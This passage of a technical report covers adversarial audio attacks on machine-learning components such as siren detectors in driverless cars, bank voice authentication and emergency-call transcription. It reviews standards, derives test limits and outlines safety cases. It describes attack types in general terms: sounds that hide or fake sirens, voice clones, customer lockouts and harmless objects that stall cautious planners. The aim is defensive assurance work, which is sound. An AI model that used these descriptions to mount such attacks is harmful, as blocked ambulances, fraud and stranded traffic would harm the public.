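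ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles. The developer sets safety requirements for the component, including its robustness, specifies suitable data and argues from evidence that the component meets the requirements. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires such an argument for the whole vehicle and lists many topics the argument should address, but it leaves the performance targets to the developer.

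All five documents can apply to a siren detector as part of the vehicle's perception system. None sets a pass mark for performance on adversarial audio, and none seems to prescribe a test for microphones.

### Texas and US federal rules

Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially in Texas. The Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists what an applicant must state in writing, including that the vehicle can obey traffic law, has a recording device and can reach a safe condition if its driving system fails. The company must also give the state's public safety department a plan explaining how emergency workers should interact with the vehicle.

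These conditions do not include a siren test, but a car may still need to hear sirens to comply with traffic law. Texas drivers must give way to an approaching emergency vehicle that is using its siren and lights, and also to a police vehicle lawfully using only a siren. A car that relies on its cameras to confirm every siren could break the law by failing to give way to a police vehicle that is using only its siren.

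The department can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorisation if a vehicle has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It says it is unlikely to act in less serious cases. A car that delays an ambulance by a minute could meet that threshold, depending on the patient and on what investigators can prove. The recording device could help investigators if it stores the siren detector's output as well as the video. The published conditions do not list what the device must record, so an assessor should check this.

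At the federal level, *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) notes that NHTSA's letter sets no performance standard and is not a binding rule. On 30 July, the agency announced work on a first national performance standard for autonomous vehicles, supported by a three-year partnership, and a revision of its guidance that will cover emergency responders. The interim final rule in the same package only makes it easier for vehicles to qualify for exemptions. *The On-Ramp* (Venable, 2026) reports that NHTSA also plans an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on how to assess driving systems. Such a notice is an early step, so a binding test is probably still years away.

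The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would require operators to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to keep cars out of a closed area within two minutes of a notice. According to Fischer, it would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for how vehicles support responders. The notices would help even if a car's microphones had failed or an attacker had fooled them, but operators would need a way to reject forged notices.

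### Alarms and aircraft

Standards for burglar alarms come closest to a pass-or-fail test. The European standard for acoustic glass-break detectors, EN 50131-2-7-1, includes tests with real breaking glass, tests in which the detector must ignore harmless knocks and noises, and protection against tampering. The wider EN 50131 series sorts alarm systems into four grades by the intruder's expected knowledge and tools, from grade 1, for intruders who know little about alarms, to grade 4, for those who can plan the break-in in detail and substitute parts of the system. The grades define the kind of intruder an alarm should withstand, but they do not require testing with computed adversarial audio. Gunshot detectors do not seem to have a comparable, widely used product standard.

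In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European aviation safety agency EASA tells applicants to identify security risks specific to AI and to show that the trained model is robust. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI safety describes a plan rather than detailed requirements. The European Union's Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules, so Article 15 of the Act may eventually influence them.

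DO-326A, an older aircraft security standard, is also unclear about whether it covers attacks made with sound. It defines the attacks it addresses as unauthorised electronic interaction, which includes forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. If someone plays a false instruction through a loudspeaker near a cockpit microphone, one assessor could call the resulting input forged data, and another could call the use of the loudspeaker a physical attack.

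### The rules side by side

| Rule or standard | Applies to | Force in December 2026 | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Emergency call triage and other high-risk uses | Law, but duties start in December 2027 or later | Principle; names adversarial examples |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Draft | Process and promised criteria; covers adversarial examples |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness of AI | Draft | High-level requirements |
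| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles in the EU and some other countries | Binding | Process; lists sensor manipulation |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Vehicle cybersecurity | Voluntary | Process for rating any deliberate attack |
| ISO 21448 | Vehicle hazards without a fault | Voluntary | Process; excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in vehicles | Voluntary | Process; includes robustness |
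| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Voluntary | Process for building a safety argument |
| Texas authorisation | Commercial driverless vehicles | Binding | Principles and an emergency plan |
| NHTSA letter | Developers of driverless vehicles | Not binding | Principle |
| EN 50131-2-7-1 | Acoustic glass-break detectors | Voluntary unless a contract or insurer requires it | Pass-or-fail tests, but none for computed attacks |
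| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Guidance | Process; includes AI-specific attacks |

### Do process standards already cover adversarial audio?

Standards that set out a process, such as ISO/SAE 21434, arguably cover attacks that use sound. An engineer who follows ISO/SAE 21434 starts from the harm, so the analysis includes a car that ignores an ambulance, whatever the method of attack. The engineer then has to ask how someone could cause that harm, and playing a sound is an obvious answer. Engineers following a process can consider a new attack as soon as researchers publish it, whereas a standard that listed particular attacks would soon be out of date, as has probably happened with FIDO's difficulty levels for synthetic speech.

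But two competent people can follow the same process and disagree completely. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 offers a points system for rating how hard an attack is. More points mean a harder attack: a total of up to 13 counts as highly feasible, and 25 or more as very low feasibility. Here are two invented ratings of a computed sound that hides a siren:

| Factor | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
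| Time needed | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Skill | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 8, highly feasible | 38, very low feasibility |

The first assessor assumes that an attacker can build the sound using a public model, while the second assumes that the attacker needs the product's own network. Both have filled in the form correctly, but the first would probably demand a defence and the second might accept the risk. Torp and colleagues' results support the first assessor if the product is based on a public model. A transfer test would settle the question for this detector, but the points system lets an assessor give a rating without one.

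Even if both assessors agreed on a pass mark, they could reach different verdicts by choosing different attacks. Suppose both accept a word error rate of up to 20% under attack for a speech recogniser protected by diffusion cleaning. Judging by the comparison of defences described earlier, the recogniser would pass easily under a standard gradient attack and fail badly under the vocoder attack.

Critics of fixed tests usually object that suppliers learn to pass them and nothing else. A single limit would make little sense for both a dashboard light and an emergency stop. A standard could avoid most of these problems by naming a minimum set of attacks, updating it regularly and requiring suppliers to justify their own limits before testing. The alarm grades already do something similar for the intruder's skill and tools.

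Existing process standards cover adversarial audio, but they do not make the results of different assessments comparable. A certificate under UN Regulation 155 is good evidence that a manufacturer has a method for finding threats, but weak evidence that its siren detector resists any particular threat. The buyer should ask for the analysis behind the certificate, including which sounds the testers played, what they knew about the model and how they defined failure before testing.

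## Setting robustness requirements and showing that they are met

Where no rule sets a pass mark, the assessor has to derive one from how much harm people can tolerate. The pass mark determines how many trials the test needs, and the assessor should record both before testing starts.

### From tolerable harm to a limit

The expected number of harmful outcomes a year is

H = N × a × c

where N is the number of attack attempts a year, a is the share that fool the audio component, and c is the share of those that also get past the cross-check.

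In this example with invented figures, a driverless taxi company expects 100 attempts a year to hide a siren from its cars and can tolerate one blocked ambulance in ten years. H must therefore be at most 0.1, and a × c at most 0.1 / 100 = 0.001.

Without a cross-check, c is 1, so no more than one attempt in 1,000 may succeed against the audio component. If the cars also have cameras that miss the ambulance 5% of the time, independently of the microphones, c is 0.05 and up to 2% of attempts may succeed. But if an attacker finds one attack that defeats both the cameras and the microphones, c is 1 again and the limit returns to one in 1,000.

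"One in ten years" is an average, so a company that exactly meets this target still has a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of at least one blocked ambulance within ten years. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a limit about 20 times stricter.

N is usually the least certain figure, because nobody has good counts of attacks and people copy the ones that succeed. If someone publishes a sound that works, others could make 100 attempts in an evening. The assessor should therefore calculate the limit for several values of N. At 1,000 attempts a year, the limit falls from 0.001 to 0.0001.

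### How many trials a limit takes

If an attack succeeds with probability a, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − a)ⁿ. After n trials without a success, the 95% upper bound is the value of a at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − a)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − a) ≈ −3. For small a, ln(1 − a) is close to −a, so

a ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact formula gives 149 clean trials for a limit of 2% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The table applies it to the taxi company with different cross-checks.

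| Cross-check | Attacks that get past it (c) | Limit for the audio component | Trials with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one attack defeats both | 100% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Cameras at night that miss 40% | 40% | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| Misses 5%, but a tenth of successful audio attacks always defeat it too | 14.5% | 0.69% | 433 |
| Independent, misses 5% | 5% | 2% | 149 |

A longer test can allow some successful attacks. For the 2% limit, a system can pass with one successful attack in 236 trials or two in 313. The tester has to choose the length beforehand, because adding trials after each successful attack until the total passes makes a system that exceeds the limit more likely to pass.

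Testing the audio component and the cross-check separately takes about as many attempts as testing the whole system if only 2% of attacks fool the audio component. Testing the whole system takes 2,995 trials. Showing that the audio component fails at most 2% of the time takes 149, and showing that the cross-check fails at most 5% of the time takes 59. But those 59 trials should use attacks that have already fooled the audio component, and at a 2% success rate, collecting them takes about 2,950 attempts.

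A tester can work around this by forcing the audio component to output "no siren" and then attacking the camera. This shows how well the camera withstands attacks in general, but not attacks that fool both components, so the tester still needs the joint attack described earlier.

#### Trials that repeat each other

The rule of three works only for independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. Playing one recording 149 times to one parked car mostly tests that recording and that car.

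The same problem affects the spoofing test in the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), because its 150 attempts per attack type involve only 15 people. If clones of a given person either always pass or always fail, 150 attempts provide no more information than 15 would. If no attempt succeeds, the upper bound is then 18% of people instead of 2% of attempts.

For ordinary errors, the FIDO Alliance handles such repetition by bootstrapping. The laboratory draws people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, then draws from each person's attempts in the same way and recalculates the error rate. It repeats this at least 1,000 times and takes the value that 80% of the results fall below. This value must be below the limit, so a product needs a measured false match rate of about 1 in 13,000 to pass a limit of 1 in 10,000.

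The spoofing test has no such margin. A product can have 10 successful spoofs and still pass under the 7% limit, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate is then about 11%, even if every attempt is independent. The FIDO Alliance expects suppliers to aim well below the limit so that they do not fail by chance. A buyer who needs a true rate below 7% should still ask for the upper bound.

### Why clean trials do not rule out a successful attack

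The bound applies only to the kinds of attack that the tester sampled. Suppose an attacker could play any of 1,000 different sounds, of which five always hide the siren. A tester who picks sounds at random has a 47% chance of seeing no failures in 149 trials. The tester would then be right to conclude that fewer than 2% of the sounds work, since the true figure is 0.5%. But an attacker who buys the same detector and tests the sounds in turn will need about 167 tries on average to find one that works, and can then use that sound successfully every time.

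Medicine has a similar problem with rare side effects. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

The tester therefore needs to look for the strongest attack within a stated budget, and stop changing it, before counting how often it succeeds. The search should include attacks adapted to the defences. The trials that count towards the limit use new recordings, speakers and places, because the attack that did best in the search probably did so partly by luck. If the attack has to work on speech or sirens that the attacker has not heard, the tester must not refit it to each new recording.

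### Three model requirements

The numbers in these requirements are proposals, and the attack frequencies behind them are invented. An operator should replace them with its own.

The requirements describe the attacker's effort using elements of a scheme that the FIDO Alliance uses. The scheme rates much the same factors as the ISO/SAE 21434 points system, plus access to the victim's biometric data. The alliance assumes that knowledge of the product is public and access to it is easy, because anyone can buy a sample. The evaluation method behind the scheme scores the effort of finding an attack separately from that of carrying it out. This suits audio, where an attacker may practice for months and then play the attack only once.

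Each requirement also includes performance without an attack, measured at the same settings. Otherwise, a supplier could use a strict threshold for the attack test and a lenient one to show that the system rarely rejects customers.

#### Voice authentication for a telephone bank

| Item | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Fraudster with three minutes of the customer's recorded speech |
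| Route | Telephone line, plus digital injection if the bank's app accepts audio |
| Attack effort | One week of skilled work with any cloning tool on sale, then five attempts per customer |
| Measured output | Whether the complete voice check accepts the caller at least once |
| Limit | 10% of attacked customers, separately for each cloning tool |
| Without an attack | Rejects at most 5% of genuine calls, and at most 6% in any age, sex or language group; accepts at most 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors |
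| Fallback | A code from the customer's registered device |

The limit assumes that fraudsters attack 1,000 customers a year and that the bank tolerates ten cases (1%) in which a fraudster hears the customer's balance. If a second factor independently stops 90% of the fraudsters who pass the voice check, the voice check can fail for up to 10% of attacked customers. Payments need stronger approval, whatever the result of the voice check.

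The test counts customers rather than attempts because repeated attempts on one person are not independent evidence. For each cloning tool, the system passes if no attack succeeds against any of 29 customers, or if attacks succeed against only one of 46. This limit is strict. Five independent attempts would stay within it only if each succeeded about 2% of the time, whereas 43% to 83% of Hong and colleagues' clones passed a speaker check that had no spoofing detector. A bank whose system fails can keep its telephone service and give no weight to a voice match.

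The 5% and 1-in-10,000 figures follow existing biometric rules. The 6% figure comes from an optional FIDO Alliance test, requiring at least 245 people, for differences between age, gender and skin-tone groups. The alliance suggests spoken language as a further category for voice.

The requirement includes digital injection because a spoofing certificate may not cover it. *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC, 2023), the standard for testing spoofing detectors, covers only attacks at the capture device, which for voice is the microphone. The FIDO Alliance asks suppliers of remote face checks to document their protection against injection, but its rule does not yet include an attack test. The Kantara Initiative's new criteria cover detection of injection attacks, according to Biometric Update.

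A bank can also refer to *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (ISO/IEC, 2020) for an evaluation by a security laboratory. The standard applies the general criteria for evaluating the security of IT products to spoofing detectors and sets out duties for both the developer and the evaluator.

#### Siren detection in a driverless car

| Item | Proposed requirement |
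|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who can buy the car's microphone unit and download public models |
| Route | Loudspeaker at the roadside or on another vehicle, at least 2 metres from the microphones |
| Attack effort | One month of expert work, then one pass at the scene |
| Measured output | Whether the detector reports a real siren in time, and what the car does |
| Limit for a hidden siren | Detector misses 2%; car blocks the ambulance in 0.1% of attempts |
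| Limit for a false siren | Car brakes hard, changes lane or stops in a traffic lane in 2% of attempts |
| Without an attack | Car clears the ambulance's path at least two seconds before it arrives in 99% of runs; at most one needless slowdown per 100 hours |
| Fallback | Car slows, keeps out of junctions and drives on to a place where it can pull over |

The limits for a hidden siren come from the taxi company's calculation. Nobody is likely to drive 2,995 runs on a test track, so most of the runs for the 0.1% limit would use recorded or simulated sensor data. The tester has to repeat a sample of these runs on the track to check that the simulation predicts what the car does. The 2% limit for the detector alone applies only if the cross-check is independent.

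The false siren limit is looser because one needless stop usually does less harm than a blocked ambulance. The limit applies to the car's response, not the detector's output. A company that expects many false siren pranks would need a stricter limit.

The rule of three also applies to rates over time. If a detector causes no needless slowdowns in T representative hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such slowdowns is about 3 / T per hour. Showing a rate below one per 100 hours takes 300 hours with none, which ten cars could record in a few days. Showing 99% success when there is no attack takes 299 runs with no failures, divided between day and night and between visible and hidden ambulances.

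The distance of 2 metres excludes people who can touch the car, because they can simply cover the microphones.

#### Transcription of emergency calls

| Item | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone near the caller, or the publisher of audio playing in the room |
| Route | Loudspeaker to the caller's phone, then the telephone network |
| Attack effort | One month of expert work on public models, without knowing what the caller will say |
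| Measured output | A dangerous change to an address, symptom, weapon or negation |
| Limit | 1% of attacked calls |
| Without an attack | No more dangerous errors than in call-takers' own notes of the same calls |
| Fallback | A person works from the live audio, and software stops acting on the transcript |

A hoax caller can send an ambulance to the wrong house by lying, so the caller counts as an attacker only if their audio makes software do something that an ordinary lie could not, such as closing other calls. A centre that lets software act on transcripts needs a separate limit for such attacks.

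The 1% limit assumes 20 attacked calls a year and allows one wrong dispatch in 50 years, or one per 1,000 attacked calls. If the call-taker reads back the address and main symptom and this misses one error in ten, transcripts can contain dangerous changes in at most 1% of attacked calls. Showing that a system meets this limit takes 299 attack trials with no dangerous changes. GhostPrefix, with full access and a nearby loudspeaker, inserted phrases in 77% to 95% of trials, and even a tenth of that rate would exceed the limit.

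There is no obvious pass mark for performance when the system is not under attack, so the requirement uses call-takers' notes as a baseline. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that such comparisons often rely on human practices that nobody formally certified. Here, evaluators can at least check both the notes and the transcript against the recorded call.

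### When caution becomes the target

Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed events, and vice versa. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines attacks on a car's laser scanner. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. But this rule also delays braking for real obstacles until the third frame. A more cautious fallback policy reduced collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% in highway runs where the system missed obstacles, but increased travel time by 6.8%.

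That looks like a good trade-off if the errors are accidental, but an attacker can trigger the cautious behaviour on purpose. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that would stop a driverless car without being in its way. They tested three planning programs from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware and found nine weaknesses. Seven could stop the car permanently, and some needed only cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road.

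One weakness in the Apollo driving software comes from a safety margin. The software keeps 0.4 metres clear of every stationary object and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining width is less than the car's 2.11 metres. If a lane is 2.9 metres wide and has a box just outside each edge, the software calculates a remaining width of 2.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 2.1 metres and stops the car, although the lane is empty.

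Wan and colleagues think developers prefer caution because one fatal crash can bring lawsuits and end a business. Remote staff cannot always help when a car gets stuck. In a video the team cites, a Waymo car got stuck beside traffic cones that were not blocking its way. It called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and the delay lasted more than ten minutes. The cause is not public, but the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so the team suspects the planning software.

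Stopping is also dangerous when the car is in the wrong place. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) analyses publicly documented incidents in which driverless cars' fallback behaviour obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency crews or made access difficult for passengers and pedestrians. It argues that such cars need ways to interact with people, including recognising who has authority to direct them.

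Attackers can exploit sound in a similar way. If a car stops whenever it hears a siren it cannot locate, an attacker can hold up traffic by playing a recorded siren from a hidden loudspeaker. If it stops whenever noise could be masking a siren, playing plain noise can have the same effect. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes planners that assume a blind spot contains an obstacle. A planner that assumed an ambulance was nearby whenever noise could hide its siren would be easy to exploit. The review found that designers rarely analyse how fallback actions depend on the perception software that triggers them.

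Zhang and colleagues also suggest that attackers could use a series of false objects and movements to keep a vehicle at a junction indefinitely. A test should therefore repeat the trigger after the car recovers. A reasonable addition to the siren requirement is that sound alone must not keep the car stationary in a traffic lane for more than a minute.

#### Locking out a customer

Attackers can also use limits on failed attempts to lock customers out. If a bank without a spoofing detector applied the NIST limits described earlier to voice, an attacker could lock out a customer by deliberately failing 50 times. This would take 45 waits of 30 seconds, or 22.5 minutes, plus the time spent talking. The attack would be much quicker at a bank that switches off voice authentication after five failures.

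Temoshok and colleagues suggest tests to detect bots, waits between attempts that grow from 30 seconds to as long as an hour, and checks on location, timing and other patterns. Longer waits slow the attacker, but if they apply to the whole account, they also delay the real customer. It is better to slow down only the suspicious line or device and let the customer log in with a registered device. The fallback must be at least as strong as the voice check, or an attacker could fail the voice check on purpose to reach the weaker fallback.

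An emergency centre cannot limit callers in this way. Someone who triggers many alerts can divert calls from an automated line to a few overworked staff, so the centre has to test whether its staff could cope if they had to handle every call on that line.

### Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues describe its parts as claims, arguments for those claims, and evidence such as test results. For the siren detector, the main claim could be that someone using a loudspeaker to make the car block an ambulance would succeed in no more than one in 1,000 attempts.

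| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement covers the realistic attackers | Table of harms, list of public models in the product | A cheaper route that nobody considered |
| The strongest attack found hides the siren from the detector in at most 2% of attempts | Record of the search, 149 clean trials with new recordings | A stronger attack, or trials that repeat one recording |
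| The cross-check fails in at most 5% of those cases | Attacks on both sensors, including at night | Flashing lights that disrupt the camera |
| The fallback does not create a comparable danger | Runs in which the tester triggers it repeatedly | A cheap sound that holds the car in a traffic lane |
| Cars on the road run the tested version | Version records and supplier contracts | An update without notice |

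Multiplying the 2% by the 5% to get 0.001 is valid only because the 5% applies to attacks that have already fooled the detector. Each bound also has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%.

Under UL 4600, an argument is valid only if every claim has evidence consisting of factual, objective data, as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains. A supplier's use of robust training therefore does not support a claim about ambulances unless there are results that connect the two.

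An assessor can start from an existing structure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which provides a process and reusable argument patterns for machine learning components throughout development. AMLAS helps engineers organise the evidence, but they still have to choose the attacks.

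Someone other than the developer should check the case. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited third party verify the evidence, and that a registry keep approved versions so that auditors can trace changes. The checker should receive records of failed attacks as well as successful ones, because a short or careless search can also find no successful attacks.

### Logging and retesting in service

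Safety cases traditionally assume that the approved system stays the same, but Lee and colleagues note that suppliers may change AI models without notice. An operator's contract should therefore fix the model version and require notice of any change. Voice systems may also change by themselves if they update a customer's stored voice after each successful login. In FIDO Alliance tests, the laboratory switches off such updates after an initial period, so the results may not cover a system that keeps adapting for years.

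During testing, a FIDO Alliance laboratory logs the time, the tester, the type of attempt, and the expected and actual outcomes. It also logs preparation and maintenance, such as cleaning a sensor. A service log needs to record the time, the model version and threshold, each component's score, the result of the cross-check, the action taken and any use of the fallback.

The log should also help investigators tell attacks from faults. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes an attack that used malware hidden in a working autonomous vehicle's laser scanner. A signal from about 30 metres away activated the malware, which cut off the scanner's data and caused an emergency stop that looked exactly like an ordinary fault. Combining several sensors did not prevent the attack. A car could save the raw sound and other sensor data from the 30 seconds before each fallback. By contrast, a bank that follows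 the rules from Temoshok and colleagues would have to rely mainly on scores and decisions, because those rules require systems to erase voice and other biometric samples soon after use.

An operator whose limit is one harmful outcome in ten years needs to monitor near misses, because harm is too rare to give early warning. With 100 attempts a year and a 2% failure rate, the taxi company expects an attack to fool the microphones about twice a year, and the cameras should catch nearly all of these cases. If those assumptions are right, six or more cases would occur in less than 2% of years. A count that high would therefore suggest that attacks have become more common or that the detector fails more often than it did in the test.

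New results should also change the safety case. If 149 trials were clean and the next attack succeeds, the upper bound rises from 2% to about 3.1%, and the claim of 2% no longer holds. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* proposes updating confidence in the argument while the system runs. Months without recorded attacks are weak evidence for such an update, because it may be that nobody tried.

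These are proposed responses to common events:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An attack gets past both the audio component and the cross-check | Suspend the automatic action at once and reproduce the attack |
| The cross-check stops working | Switch to the fallback until it returns |
| The supplier changes the model, threshold or microphone | Repeat the ordinary tests and the strongest known attacks before release |
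| Researchers publish an attack on a public model used in the product | Test it within two weeks; suspend the action if it exceeds the limit |
| A much better voice-cloning tool appears | Repeat the clone tests; give voice matches no weight if they fail |
| False alarms or near misses exceed the forecast | Investigate and recalculate the limit |
| Logs are missing or the software version is unknown | Suspend the action if staff cannot establish what is running |

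A suspension should disable no more of a system than is needed to remove the danger. An emergency centre can stop software from acting on transcripts and still show them to call-takers, and a bank can ignore voice matches without closing its telephone service. A driverless car that can no longer rely on its siren detector should finish its trip cautiously and leave service. Stopping every car where it is could block the ambulances that the detector was meant to help, and an attacker who knew of this rule would need only one successful attack to stop them all.
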